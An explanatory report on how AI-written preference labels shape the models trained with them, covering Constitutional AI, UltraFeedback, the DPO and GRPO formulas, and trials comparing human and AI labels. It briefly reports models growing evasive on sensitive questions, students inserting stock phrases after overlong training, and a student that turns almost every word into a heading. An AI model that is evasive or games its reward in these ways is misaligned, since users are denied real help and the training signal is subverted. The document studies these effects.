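# What AI-written preference labels imprint on the models trained with them

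## How AI-written preference labels are made and used in training

A preference label records a judgment, made by a person or a model, that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to shape a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. At first, people compared the answers. Since 2022, developers have handed more and more of this work to other language models, which cost far less. But a model that compares answers has biases, and a model trained on its labels can learn them along with what the developers wanted to teach.

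*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual training sequence. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and their choices train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the annotators are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does the annotating.

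Several models can take part, and this report names them by their roles. The student is the model being trained. A teacher writes answers for the student to imitate. A labeler compares or scores answers during training, and an evaluator grades the finished student, often by choosing between its answer and another model's. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) uses the same division but calls the labeler a "critic".

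### From two answers to a label

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on answers by many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Google's Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

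The label records the choice but not the reason for it. GPT-4's answer has the better name, but it is also longer, hedged and in full sentences, and a student trained on many such pairs can pick up any feature that the chosen answers tend to share. When hundreds of people do the labeling, some of their quirks cancel out, whereas a single model repeats its quirks throughout the dataset. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule is rough, since people can also share a bias. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, once found that its human workers had been rewarding evasive replies to sensitive questions, and that its models had become evasive as a result.

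That finding partly motivated the work that gave RLAIF its name. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels about harm. Instead, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Four times per prompt, it criticized its answer using a randomly drawn principle and then rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers.

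Labels came in at the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 provoking prompts. The researchers then gave a labeling model the conversation, one of the 16 principles and the answers marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The labels were the probabilities the model gave to A and to B as the next piece of text, so a label could be 0.8 for one answer and 0.2 for the other. These soft labels worked much better than zeros and ones. When the team had the labeler reason in writing first, its probabilities bunched near 0 and 1, and the models trained on them tended toward extreme responses until the team limited all labels to the range from 40 to 60 percent.

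Even in this founding case, the reward model learned harmlessness from the 182,831 AI labels but helpfulness from 135,296 human ones. Student models trained against it for too long began to include stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provoking prompts.

Much of the later research outside the large companies uses *UltraFeedback*, an open dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023). They gathered 63,967 instructions from six existing collections and assembled a pool of 17 models, from small open ones to GPT-4. Four models drawn at random answered each instruction. GPT-4 then read all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Any two answers with different scores make a preference pair, and the dataset contains 340,025 pairs. Because a labeler might mistake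 style for quality, the team included several sizes of model from the same family, so that answers in much the same style would vary in quality.

Scores of this kind and direct comparisons often give different results. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of the same two in 60 percent of cases, for both human and AI labelers. The labels in a dataset therefore depend on whether labelers were asked to score answers or compare them, as well as on who the labelers were.

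### What a label does to the student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not use preference labels. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it trains the student to lower −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the student assigns to that answer. The student learns only from the text, so a labeler affects what it learns only if someone has used that labeler to decide which texts to keep.

Learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how choices come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B at

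P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a wider gap between the scores moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another but not how good either one is.

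A reward model estimates r(y), the score of an answer y. Researchers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The student therefore learns from the labels only indirectly, through the reward model's generalization from them to new answers that the labeler did not see.

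Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave the reward model out. They started from a known result: the student that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, where π₀ is the student as it was before this stage. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

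DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability, divided by its starting value, rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer. The student's implied reward for an answer is given by β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Suppose that, partway through training, the implied reward for GPT-4's answer about South Africa is 1 higher than the implied reward for Flan-T5's. The formula then gives a label in favor of GPT-4's answer a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler instead chooses "Jacob Zuma", with the prompt, both answers and the student unchanged, the label has a probability of 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The first label raises the probability of GPT-4's answer relative to the other, while the flipped label lowers it and produces a larger update. Rafailov and colleagues show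 that a pair's weight in the update is proportional to the probability that the implied rewards give to the reverse order, which is 0.27 for the original label and 0.73 for the flipped one. At the start of the stage, when the student and π₀ are identical, both labels have a probability of 0.5 and the two updates are exact opposites.

A labeler can reverse the direction of a student model's training by changing which of two texts it prefers, even if it wrote neither. But it doesn't control what the texts contain, so a student trained with GPT-4's answers as the chosen texts moves toward GPT-4's writing, whatever the labeler's reasons for choosing them.

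Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, trains the student on scored answers. The student writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for problems with a checkable solution, where a correct answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. For tasks without such a check, an AI labeler can supply the score.

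If the labeler adds two points to every answer's score, the normalized scores don't change. But suppose it gives three answers a 7 and the last a 7.1, because it slightly favors a turn of phrase in the last one. After the division, the last answer stands at +1.73 and the others at −0.58, exactly as if the last had scored a 10. In this original form of GRPO, a slight but consistent preference therefore affects the student as much as a strong one whenever the answers otherwise tie.

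### AI labels, rubrics and scores in 2025 and 2026

AI labels have spread largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He also reports that companies still regard human data as a major technical advantage, and that some recent work sends the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Since 2022, developers have shifted toward having the labeling model write out its reasoning and then choose between two responses, and they now seldom use the probabilities it assigns to each.

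The most detailed recent public recipe is *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which runs through SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning that extends GRPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data for its DPO stage. A GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs. In another 125,000, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote every rejected one. No judge compared these answers, so the labels rest on the assumption that the larger model writes better. A further 10,000 pairs cover multi-turn conversations.

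For open-ended tasks, developers have started using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a single prompt. Lambert prints one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure ancient artifacts. Some criteria are strict, such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and others are loose, such as engaging language. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the rubric. It takes the question and a reference answer and produces 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for what an answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. A judge model then scores the student's answers against the rubric, and the score is the reward.

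*DR Tulu* (2025), which uses weighted rubrics to train a model for research with search tools, argues that concrete rubric items leave less room for the judge's bias. They may reduce that bias, but much of it can remain. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judge models in rubric training on medical and scientific questions and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed how good the student became. The rubric itself can also be biased. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a generated rubric that omits an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one can mislead the final reward, even when the feedback reads fluently. A model that writes the rubric can therefore influence the student without writing its training text or comparing answers.

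Anthropic still trains Claude from a constitution, which is now a long explanatory document instead of a list of principles. When Anthropic published the new version in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to make training data for future Claude models, including responses and rankings of possible responses. In May, Anthropic listed three parts of Claude's alignment training: documents consistent with the constitution, SFT on model answers to difficult questions, and a range of reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, was aimed at the values in the same document.

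### Text, choices and grades

An AI can influence training by writing text that the student model imitates. It can also choose between texts or score them, and these judgments determine how training changes the student. Grades it gives after training don't change the student, but they do affect the results researchers publish, so a lenient evaluator can make an ordinary student look successful.

These effects are hard to separate when one model has several roles. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 is both the labeler and one of the 17 writers. If every writer was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 scored one of its own answers for about 24 percent of the instructions, and any tendency of models to favor their own writing would bias those scores. A student that sounds like GPT-4 after training on this data may have learned to do so from GPT-4's answers or from how GPT-4 scored other models' answers.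 The effect of the labels is easier to isolate in Constitutional AI because the student wrote both answers in each pair, although it had already trained on another model's rewrites before any labeling began.

Some methods deliberately combine scoring with imitation. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert presents as a core technique of current training, the student writes the answer and a teacher scores each piece of it. The score is positive where the teacher gives that piece a higher probability than the student does, so training moves the student toward the text the teacher would have written.

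In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues built each preference pair from one answer by the teacher and one by the student, because students did better that way than with two answers of their own. They also used the same model as labeler and evaluator, with the same instructions, so that the test would measure what the training had aimed at. That was sensible for comparing AI labels with SFT under favorable conditions. But when GPT-4 is teacher, labeler and evaluator, a higher win rate, the share of prompts on which the evaluator prefers the student's answer, has several possible causes. The student may have learned from GPT-4's answers or from its labels, and GPT-4 may also favor writing that resembles its own. To isolate the labeler's effect, an experiment must keep the answers fixed, change only the labeler, and use an evaluator that has no tie to either labeler.

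## Trials of AI labels against human labels

In 2022, Constitutional AI gave the first evidence of how models trained on AI labels compare with models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to converse with two models at once and pick the more helpful or more harmless answer at each turn. They computed Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, from 10,274 helpfulness choices and 8,135 harmlessness choices across 24 snapshots of models in training. The models trained with AI labels for harmlessness were clearly more harmless than those trained with human labels, and only slightly less helpful.

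The two kinds of student differed in more than their labels. The AI-labeled students started reinforcement learning from a model already trained on rewritten, less harmful answers, while the human-labeled students started from a pretrained model. The instructions to workers also changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it told workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded refusals to engage. It told the workers who tested the finished students to prefer, among harmless answers, the one that explained its objection, so the test penalized such refusals. The human-labeled students' harmlessness scores fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect the cause was growing evasiveness. Both kinds of student became less harmful throughout training when scored by a model that predicts people's harm ratings from 0 to 4.

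### The Google trial of 2023

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came much closer to changing only the labeler. They took existing datasets of human comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The datasets are older than PaLM 2, so the labeler had written none of the answers.

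The students were trained to summarize Reddit posts and to produce helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labeled student's summaries to those of the SFT model 71 percent of the time, and the human-labeled student's 73 percent of the time. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63 and 64 percent. When evaluators compared the two students directly, the AI-labeled student won 50 percent of the summary comparisons and 52 percent of the dialogue comparisons. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

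For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each answer separately because many were equally safe. They rated 88 percent of the AI-labeled student's answers harmless, against 76 percent for the human-labeled student and 64 percent for the SFT model. Noise in the human labels might explain the gap between the two students. The reward model trained on those labels predicted new human choices correctly 72.1 percent of the time for harmlessness, compared with 79.3 percent for summaries. The labels came from Anthropic's earlier collection and are suspected of favoring evasive answers, but that doesn't explain the gap because an evasive answer would have passed this test.

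Length accounts for a good part of the gains over SFT. The two trained students' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model's, and people often favor longer text. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length, the students' win rates against the SFT model would fall from 71 and 73 percent to 59 and 61 percent. More than half of each student's lead disappeared, but the two students stayed about level with each other.

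PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the student it labeled for, so the team repeated the summary task with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeler. The new student still beat the SFT model 68 percent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 percent with the large labeler. This is surprising because the small labeler agreed with the human choice on only 62.7 percent of the test pairs, and when the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, it chose the summary in the same position 56 percent of the time. The team had asked it about every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels much of this position bias.

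The last variant dropped the reward model. The small labeler rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeler gave to each. This student beat the SFT model on 74 percent of summaries and the student trained on the same labeler's preference labels on 60 percent. Lee and colleagues think the reward model had been losing information, and that it also becomes less accurate during training because it learns from early answers but grades later ones that look different. In helpful dialogue, the direct scores gave a 66 percent win rate over the starting model. There the labeler and the starting model were the same, so the improvement can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge, even if, as Sharma and colleagues argue, a stronger teacher explains many of the gains that other trials credit to AI labels.

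These are early results from one company's models, now several generations old.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Few recent trials seem to have trained otherwise identical students on human and AI labels for the same pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports one that used labelers of only 125 million and 500 million parameters. Each labeler learned from the human labels on 30 percent of a dataset and then labeled the other 70 percent. One copy of a much larger student trained on those AI labels, and another trained on the human labels for the same pairs. An outside reward model compared each student's answers with those of its own SFT version. The figures below give the percentage of answers on which the student trained with DPO scored higher than its SFT version. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and TL;DR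 is the collection of Reddit summaries.

| Student and dataset | Human labels | AI labels | AI labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| OPT-13B, TL;DR | 57.0 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HH-RLHF | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TL;DR | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |

In the trial's third dataset, UltraFeedback, the labels treated as human came from GPT-4. On the other two datasets, with DPO and two variants of it, results ranged from 6.5 points in favor of human labels to 4.6 points in favor of unweighted AI labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, so much of that spread may be due to chance.

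The near-tie is strange because labelers trained by the unweighted method matched the human choice on only about 52 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance. Yet the Qwen student trained on such labels beat its SFT version 81.4 percent of the time. One possible explanation is that the labelers predicted human choices poorly but consistently selected for something else, such as length. The student's score would then rise if the outside reward model gave higher scores for the same thing.

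The last column uses a better labeler, right on roughly 63 percent of those pairs, and also gives each pair a weight of 2(σ(d) − 0.5), where d is the difference between the labeler's scores for the two answers. A tie gets a weight of 0, and a difference of 1 gets 0.46. Students trained on these labels usually did better than those trained on human labels. But the human labels had no weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weighting from that of the labeler. All the labelers had also been trained on labels from the same pool of annotators they were replacing. Afzali and colleagues show that a tiny model can stand in for missing annotators, but this doesn't show how a large model with its own preferences would do.

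*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025), which produced the reward model used to grade the HH-RLHF students, also compared human and AI labelers. The project started with a reward model trained on a small, clean dataset, then added public preference pairs after either language models or people had checked the labels. Checking by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, and checking by people raised it by 2.3 points.

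A second experiment shows that the human advantage came mostly from the help annotators had. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a baseline of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and leading language models. Unaided people were not far ahead of the AI, and the best human labels came from people who had AI help but made the final decision themselves.

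Neither experiment trained a student model on these labels, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better student. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label summaries once with a short prompt and once with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The reward model from the short prompt predicted human choices 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for the one from the detailed prompt. But people preferred the detailed-prompt student's summaries to the short-prompt student's 59 percent of the time.

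### How often the labelers agree

Checking whether AI and human labels match takes far less work than training a student model on each. The natural baseline is how often two people agree, since no labeler can be expected to predict people's labels much better than people predict each other's.

With its best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, 72.1 percent of harmlessness pairs and 69.1 percent of helpfulness pairs. The summary figure is slightly above an earlier estimate of 73 to 77 percent agreement among people, but the comparison favors the model because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, and those are presumably easier.

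*Peering Through Preferences* has a fairer test, on 500 pairs of answers that all came from one small model. Three people's votes set the correct label. A fourth person matched it 62.7 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 nearly as often, at 60.5 percent, counting half a match when only one of the two labels was a tie. Both figures are much lower than those for the summaries. Agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are, so an AI's agreement rate is hard to interpret without a human rate on the same pairs.

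In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest. It was right 61.6 percent of the time and beat chance for 79.2 percent of buyers, which the paper concludes is too low to replace human evaluation. Predicting one person's taste is harder than predicting a majority's. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instead asked people and four AI judges whether a trained model was better than its starting point. The AI majority gave the trained model 63.3 percent wins, 13.3 percent losses and 23 percent ties, while the human majority gave it 50.7 percent wins, 8.7 percent losses and about 41 percent ties. Leaving out ties, both favored the trained model by similar margins, with 83 percent wins from the AI judges and 85 percent from people. The test was small and the annotators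 were not experts.

Labels also depend on whether annotators rate answers individually or compare them directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, the two methods disagreed 60 percent of the time, but in most of those cases one produced a tie and the other a preference. They favored opposite answers in 8.9 percent of GPT-3.5's pairs and 14.2 percent of the human ones. Ties are common with ratings because the scale is coarse. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6 out of 7, and an annotator who compares two answers rated 6 may still prefer one.

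Reversals happen because people weigh the qualities of an answer differently. In one example, the annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers one at a time marked the dense answer down for its density and for straying from the instructions, and gave the dull one an average score. The choice of format may also affect how closely AI labels match human preferences. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that a model's scores matched them more often than its pairwise choices did.

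The evaluation format can even decide which labels win a trial. *Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and let each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks directly with a reference model's answers, the ranking-trained picks gained 11.2 points over an unselected answer and the rating-trained picks gained 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the ranking-trained picks gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained picks gained 5, a narrow reversal. A trial of human against AI labels could have the same problem if the evaluators' task resembles one labeler's task more than the other's.

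### Noise, bias and the price of a label

An agreement rate measures how often a labeler errs but not in which direction, and the direction determines what the student model learns. Suppose two labelers each disagree with the human majority on 250 of 1,000 pairs. The first favors the longer answer in 125 of those errors and the shorter answer in the other 125. The second favors the longer answer in 200 and the shorter in 50. Both agree with people 75 percent of the time, but only the second labeler's student learns to write longer answers.

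Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise but biased. For example, careful readers might split evenly between a concise answer and one that says the same thing with padding. Human annotators would then in effect choose at random, and the padded answer's share would typically be about 5 percentage points away from 50 percent after 100 labels and about half a point away after 10,000. If an AI labeler picks the padded answer 60 percent of the time, the share also varies in a small sample, but it settles at 60 percent as labels accumulate. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gives padding a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this advantage and only makes the reward model's estimate of it more precise.

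Random errors weaken the preference signal when one answer really is better. If careful readers would choose that answer 80 percent of the time, and annotators record the wrong choice on a quarter of all pairs, the answer is still preferred, but its share falls to 65 percent and its score advantage from 1.39 to 0.62.

When labelers share a bias, the worse answer can get most of the labels, especially if the two answers are close in quality. If a concise answer deserves a score 2 points higher than a padded one, a shared bias toward padding lowers its share of the labels from 88 to 83 percent, so it still gets most of them. If it deserves a score only 0.3 points higher, the same bias lowers its share from 57 to 47 percent, and the padded answer gets most of the labels. People disagree most on close pairs like this, so the effect of the bias is easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement.

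AI labels are cheap enough to collect in numbers that make random error a minor concern. Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06, based on GPT-4's prices in 2023 and two readings of each pair, and that a human label costs $0.67. *Peering Through Preferences* used 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5, which cost $600, or about 1.3 cents each, and 24,600 ratings, which cost $150, or 0.6 cents each. At Lee and colleagues' prices, about 112,000 AI labels cost as much as 10,000 human labels. In the padding example, using that many AI labels cuts the typical error from chance to 0.15 points, but the 10-point tilt does not change.

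If a labeler's mistakes are mostly random, averaging many of its verdicts should raise its agreement with people. Lee and colleagues tested this by having PaLM 2 Large write 16 lines of reasoning for each pair and averaging the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0 percent to between 72.8 and 76.2 percent, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the reasoning. They suspect that the added randomness made the reasoning worse, so this isn't a clean test, but averaging didn't remove the labeler's errors.

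The rule has exceptions for both human and AI labels. Workers following Anthropic's old instructions shared a preference for evasive answers, so hiring more of them would not have fixed it. Researchers know in advance that an AI labeler can favor answers in a certain position, and they can turn that bias into something close to noise by shuffling the answers. A preference for padding or for a political view has no such simple remedy unless someone has thought to look for it.

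### What equal win rates leave unmeasured

Two students can each win half of their comparisons and still be very different, for example if one is better at medical questions, the other is equally better at legal ones, and the test has the same number of each. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-labeled student sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, while the AI-labeled one sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the post. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could reveal only a large difference.

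The main trial also had limited power to detect small differences, with about 2,000 rating instances spread across several tasks and variants. With 400 instances, for example, the standard error on a true win rate of 50 percent is 2.5 points, so a real advantage of 3 or 4 points could easily look like a tie.

Part of the similarity between the two students may come from how the researchers selected them. For each student, they saved four promising versions from different points in training, had a language model judge how often each beat the SFT model, and used its judgments together with their own reading to pick the final one. An AI judge therefore influenced which version of the human-labeled student the human evaluators saw.

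The greatest gap in these trials is that evaluators judged only the overall quality or harm of Reddit post summaries and replies to everyday requests. On such prompts, a student could pick up a labeler's political leanings, moral priorities or preference for its own phrasing and still win just as many comparisons. If the evaluators shared one of the labeler's preferences, as people often do with length, the student would win more of them. Lee and colleagues warn that AI labels may transfer a labeler's biases and that reinforcement learning may amplify them. They recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment, although their own AI-labeled students did as well as the human-labeled ones or better on every task.

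## Separating the labels from the text they are attached to

A student model that trains on AI labels usually trains on new text at the same time, and either could explain an improvement. Two groups have tried to separate these effects, and their results seem to conflict. Sharma and colleagues found that students did as well by imitating a strong model's answers as by learning from its labels. A year later, Geng, Ivison and colleagues found that students could get worse by imitating weak answers, yet improve by learning to prefer those same answers to even weaker ones.

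### Imitating GPT-4 or learning from its choices

Sharma and colleagues noticed that open training recipes in 2023 often used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. To test whether this mismatch mattered, they took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that already included GPT-3.5's answers, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

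In the label condition, a student first imitated a teacher's answers to 10 percent of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 or Claude chose between the teacher's answer and one by the student, and the student then trained on those choices with DPO. In the comparison condition, a student imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts. The labeler also evaluated each finished student by comparing it with an older GPT-3 model on 805 test prompts.

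With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the labels often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT. Only Llama 7B with GPT-4's labels gained much less. But for every base model, students that imitated GPT-4's or Claude's own answers, without any labels, matched or beat the labeled students. When the same strong model was both teacher and labeler, the labels added little or nothing to SFT on its answers.

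The labels still have some value. The students with GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as labeler trained on no text written by GPT-4, yet they moved a long way toward what GPT-4 preferred. It is less clear how much of this shift was an improvement in quality, since a student that had only learned GPT-4's preference for, say, longer answers would also have scored well with GPT-4 as evaluator.

In the label stage, DPO also trained the student toward the teacher's writing whenever the labeler chose the teacher's answer. With GPT-4 as teacher, students in both conditions therefore trained on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, which makes it less surprising that they performed about equally. The experiment compares two ways of using a strong model's text, so it can't measure what the model's choices add when the text stays the same.

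Sharma and colleagues also asked why Llama 7B had gained so little. To test whether its own answers made poor training pairs, they swapped its dataset with Mistral 7B's. The figures are win rates in percent.

| Student | Trained on pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the swap made no clear difference to either student. Mistral finished 23.5 points ahead on both datasets. Mistral presumably had part of that lead before training on the labels, but Llama's weak answers evidently did not cause its lower score.

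### A toy problem with 100 answers

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason why imitation does so well on a test of preferences. They use a bandit, a simple problem in which a model picks one of a fixed set of actions and receives a reward. Their bandit has 100 possible answers, ranked by true reward. The teacher's answers center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th.

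One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers. For the other copy, the researchers draw 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers, label each pair by true reward, and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to the labels. They then compute the new student with the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the fitted reward and β = 0.1.

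The student trained on the labels improves, but the student trained to imitate the teacher ends up with a higher average reward, even though the labeler makes no mistakes and the teacher's answers are well short of the best.

Because the formula starts from the old probabilities, it limits how much the labeled student can change. Suppose the student gives a mediocre answer one time in ten and an excellent one once in a million. For the two to become equally likely, the excellent answer needs a score advantage of 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15. But 500,000 pairs contain only a million answers, so the excellent one appears about once, and the reward model has almost no data for estimating its score. An answer that the student never gives stays at probability zero whatever its score. Lowering β would make the student follow the scores more closely, including the reward model's errors.

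In the bandit, labels can only make an answer more likely if the student already produces it. In the language model experiments, each pair included a teacher's answer that the student might never have written. The bandit is closer to the setup the team had rejected, in which the student wrote both answers. It also suggests that labels should help most when the student sometimes gives answers above the 80th percentile, because a good labeler can pick them out and the student can then overtake the teacher.

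The paper's results varied with the base model, the labeler and the evaluator, all of which date from early 2024 or before. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying these results to human labels, because training on human preferences had repeatedly improved on SFT with human-written answers. They suspect that people who write answers in bulk have little reason to make them detailed, and may not know enough to do so, but still prefer detailed answers when they read them. If so, a student can learn something from human labels that human answers lack.

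A language model can use more computation to label a pair of answers than to write one answer, because labeling requires it to process the prompt and both answers. So the fact that AI labels are cheaper than human labels is not a reason to use them instead of AI-written text.

### Preferring weak answers to weaker ones

If a strong teacher's text explains most of the improvement, students should gain little from pairs of weak answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested this with UltraFeedback in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Then they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

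| Student | Before training | After imitating the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B model's gain of 0.6 points is small enough to be chance. But the same model lost 7.8 points when it was trained to imitate the same chosen answers, and the difference between the two results is too large to be chance. Geng and colleagues attribute it to the quality gap, or "delta", which is how much better the chosen answer in a pair is than the rejected one. They think a student model can learn from this gap even when both answers are worse than its own.

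These labels still came from GPT-4, a strong labeler that might have supplied the missing quality. The next experiment removed the need for judgment by defining quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers in each pair had three headings, it wrote 6.1.

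The student had learned to write more headings rather than to write three, because nothing in the data indicated a limit. A labeler's mild but consistent preference for some feature could have the same effect, and the trained student might then show that feature far more strongly than any answer the labeler approved.

Geng and colleagues then tested ordinary answer quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so it never saw an answer better than it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels instead lowered the score to 63.2, and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small but in the expected directions.

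### Doing without the labeler

The largest experiment replaced the labeler with a rule that always preferred the answer from the larger of two models. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a pool of models to answer 271,000 prompts. Some of these models have 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o then scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one.

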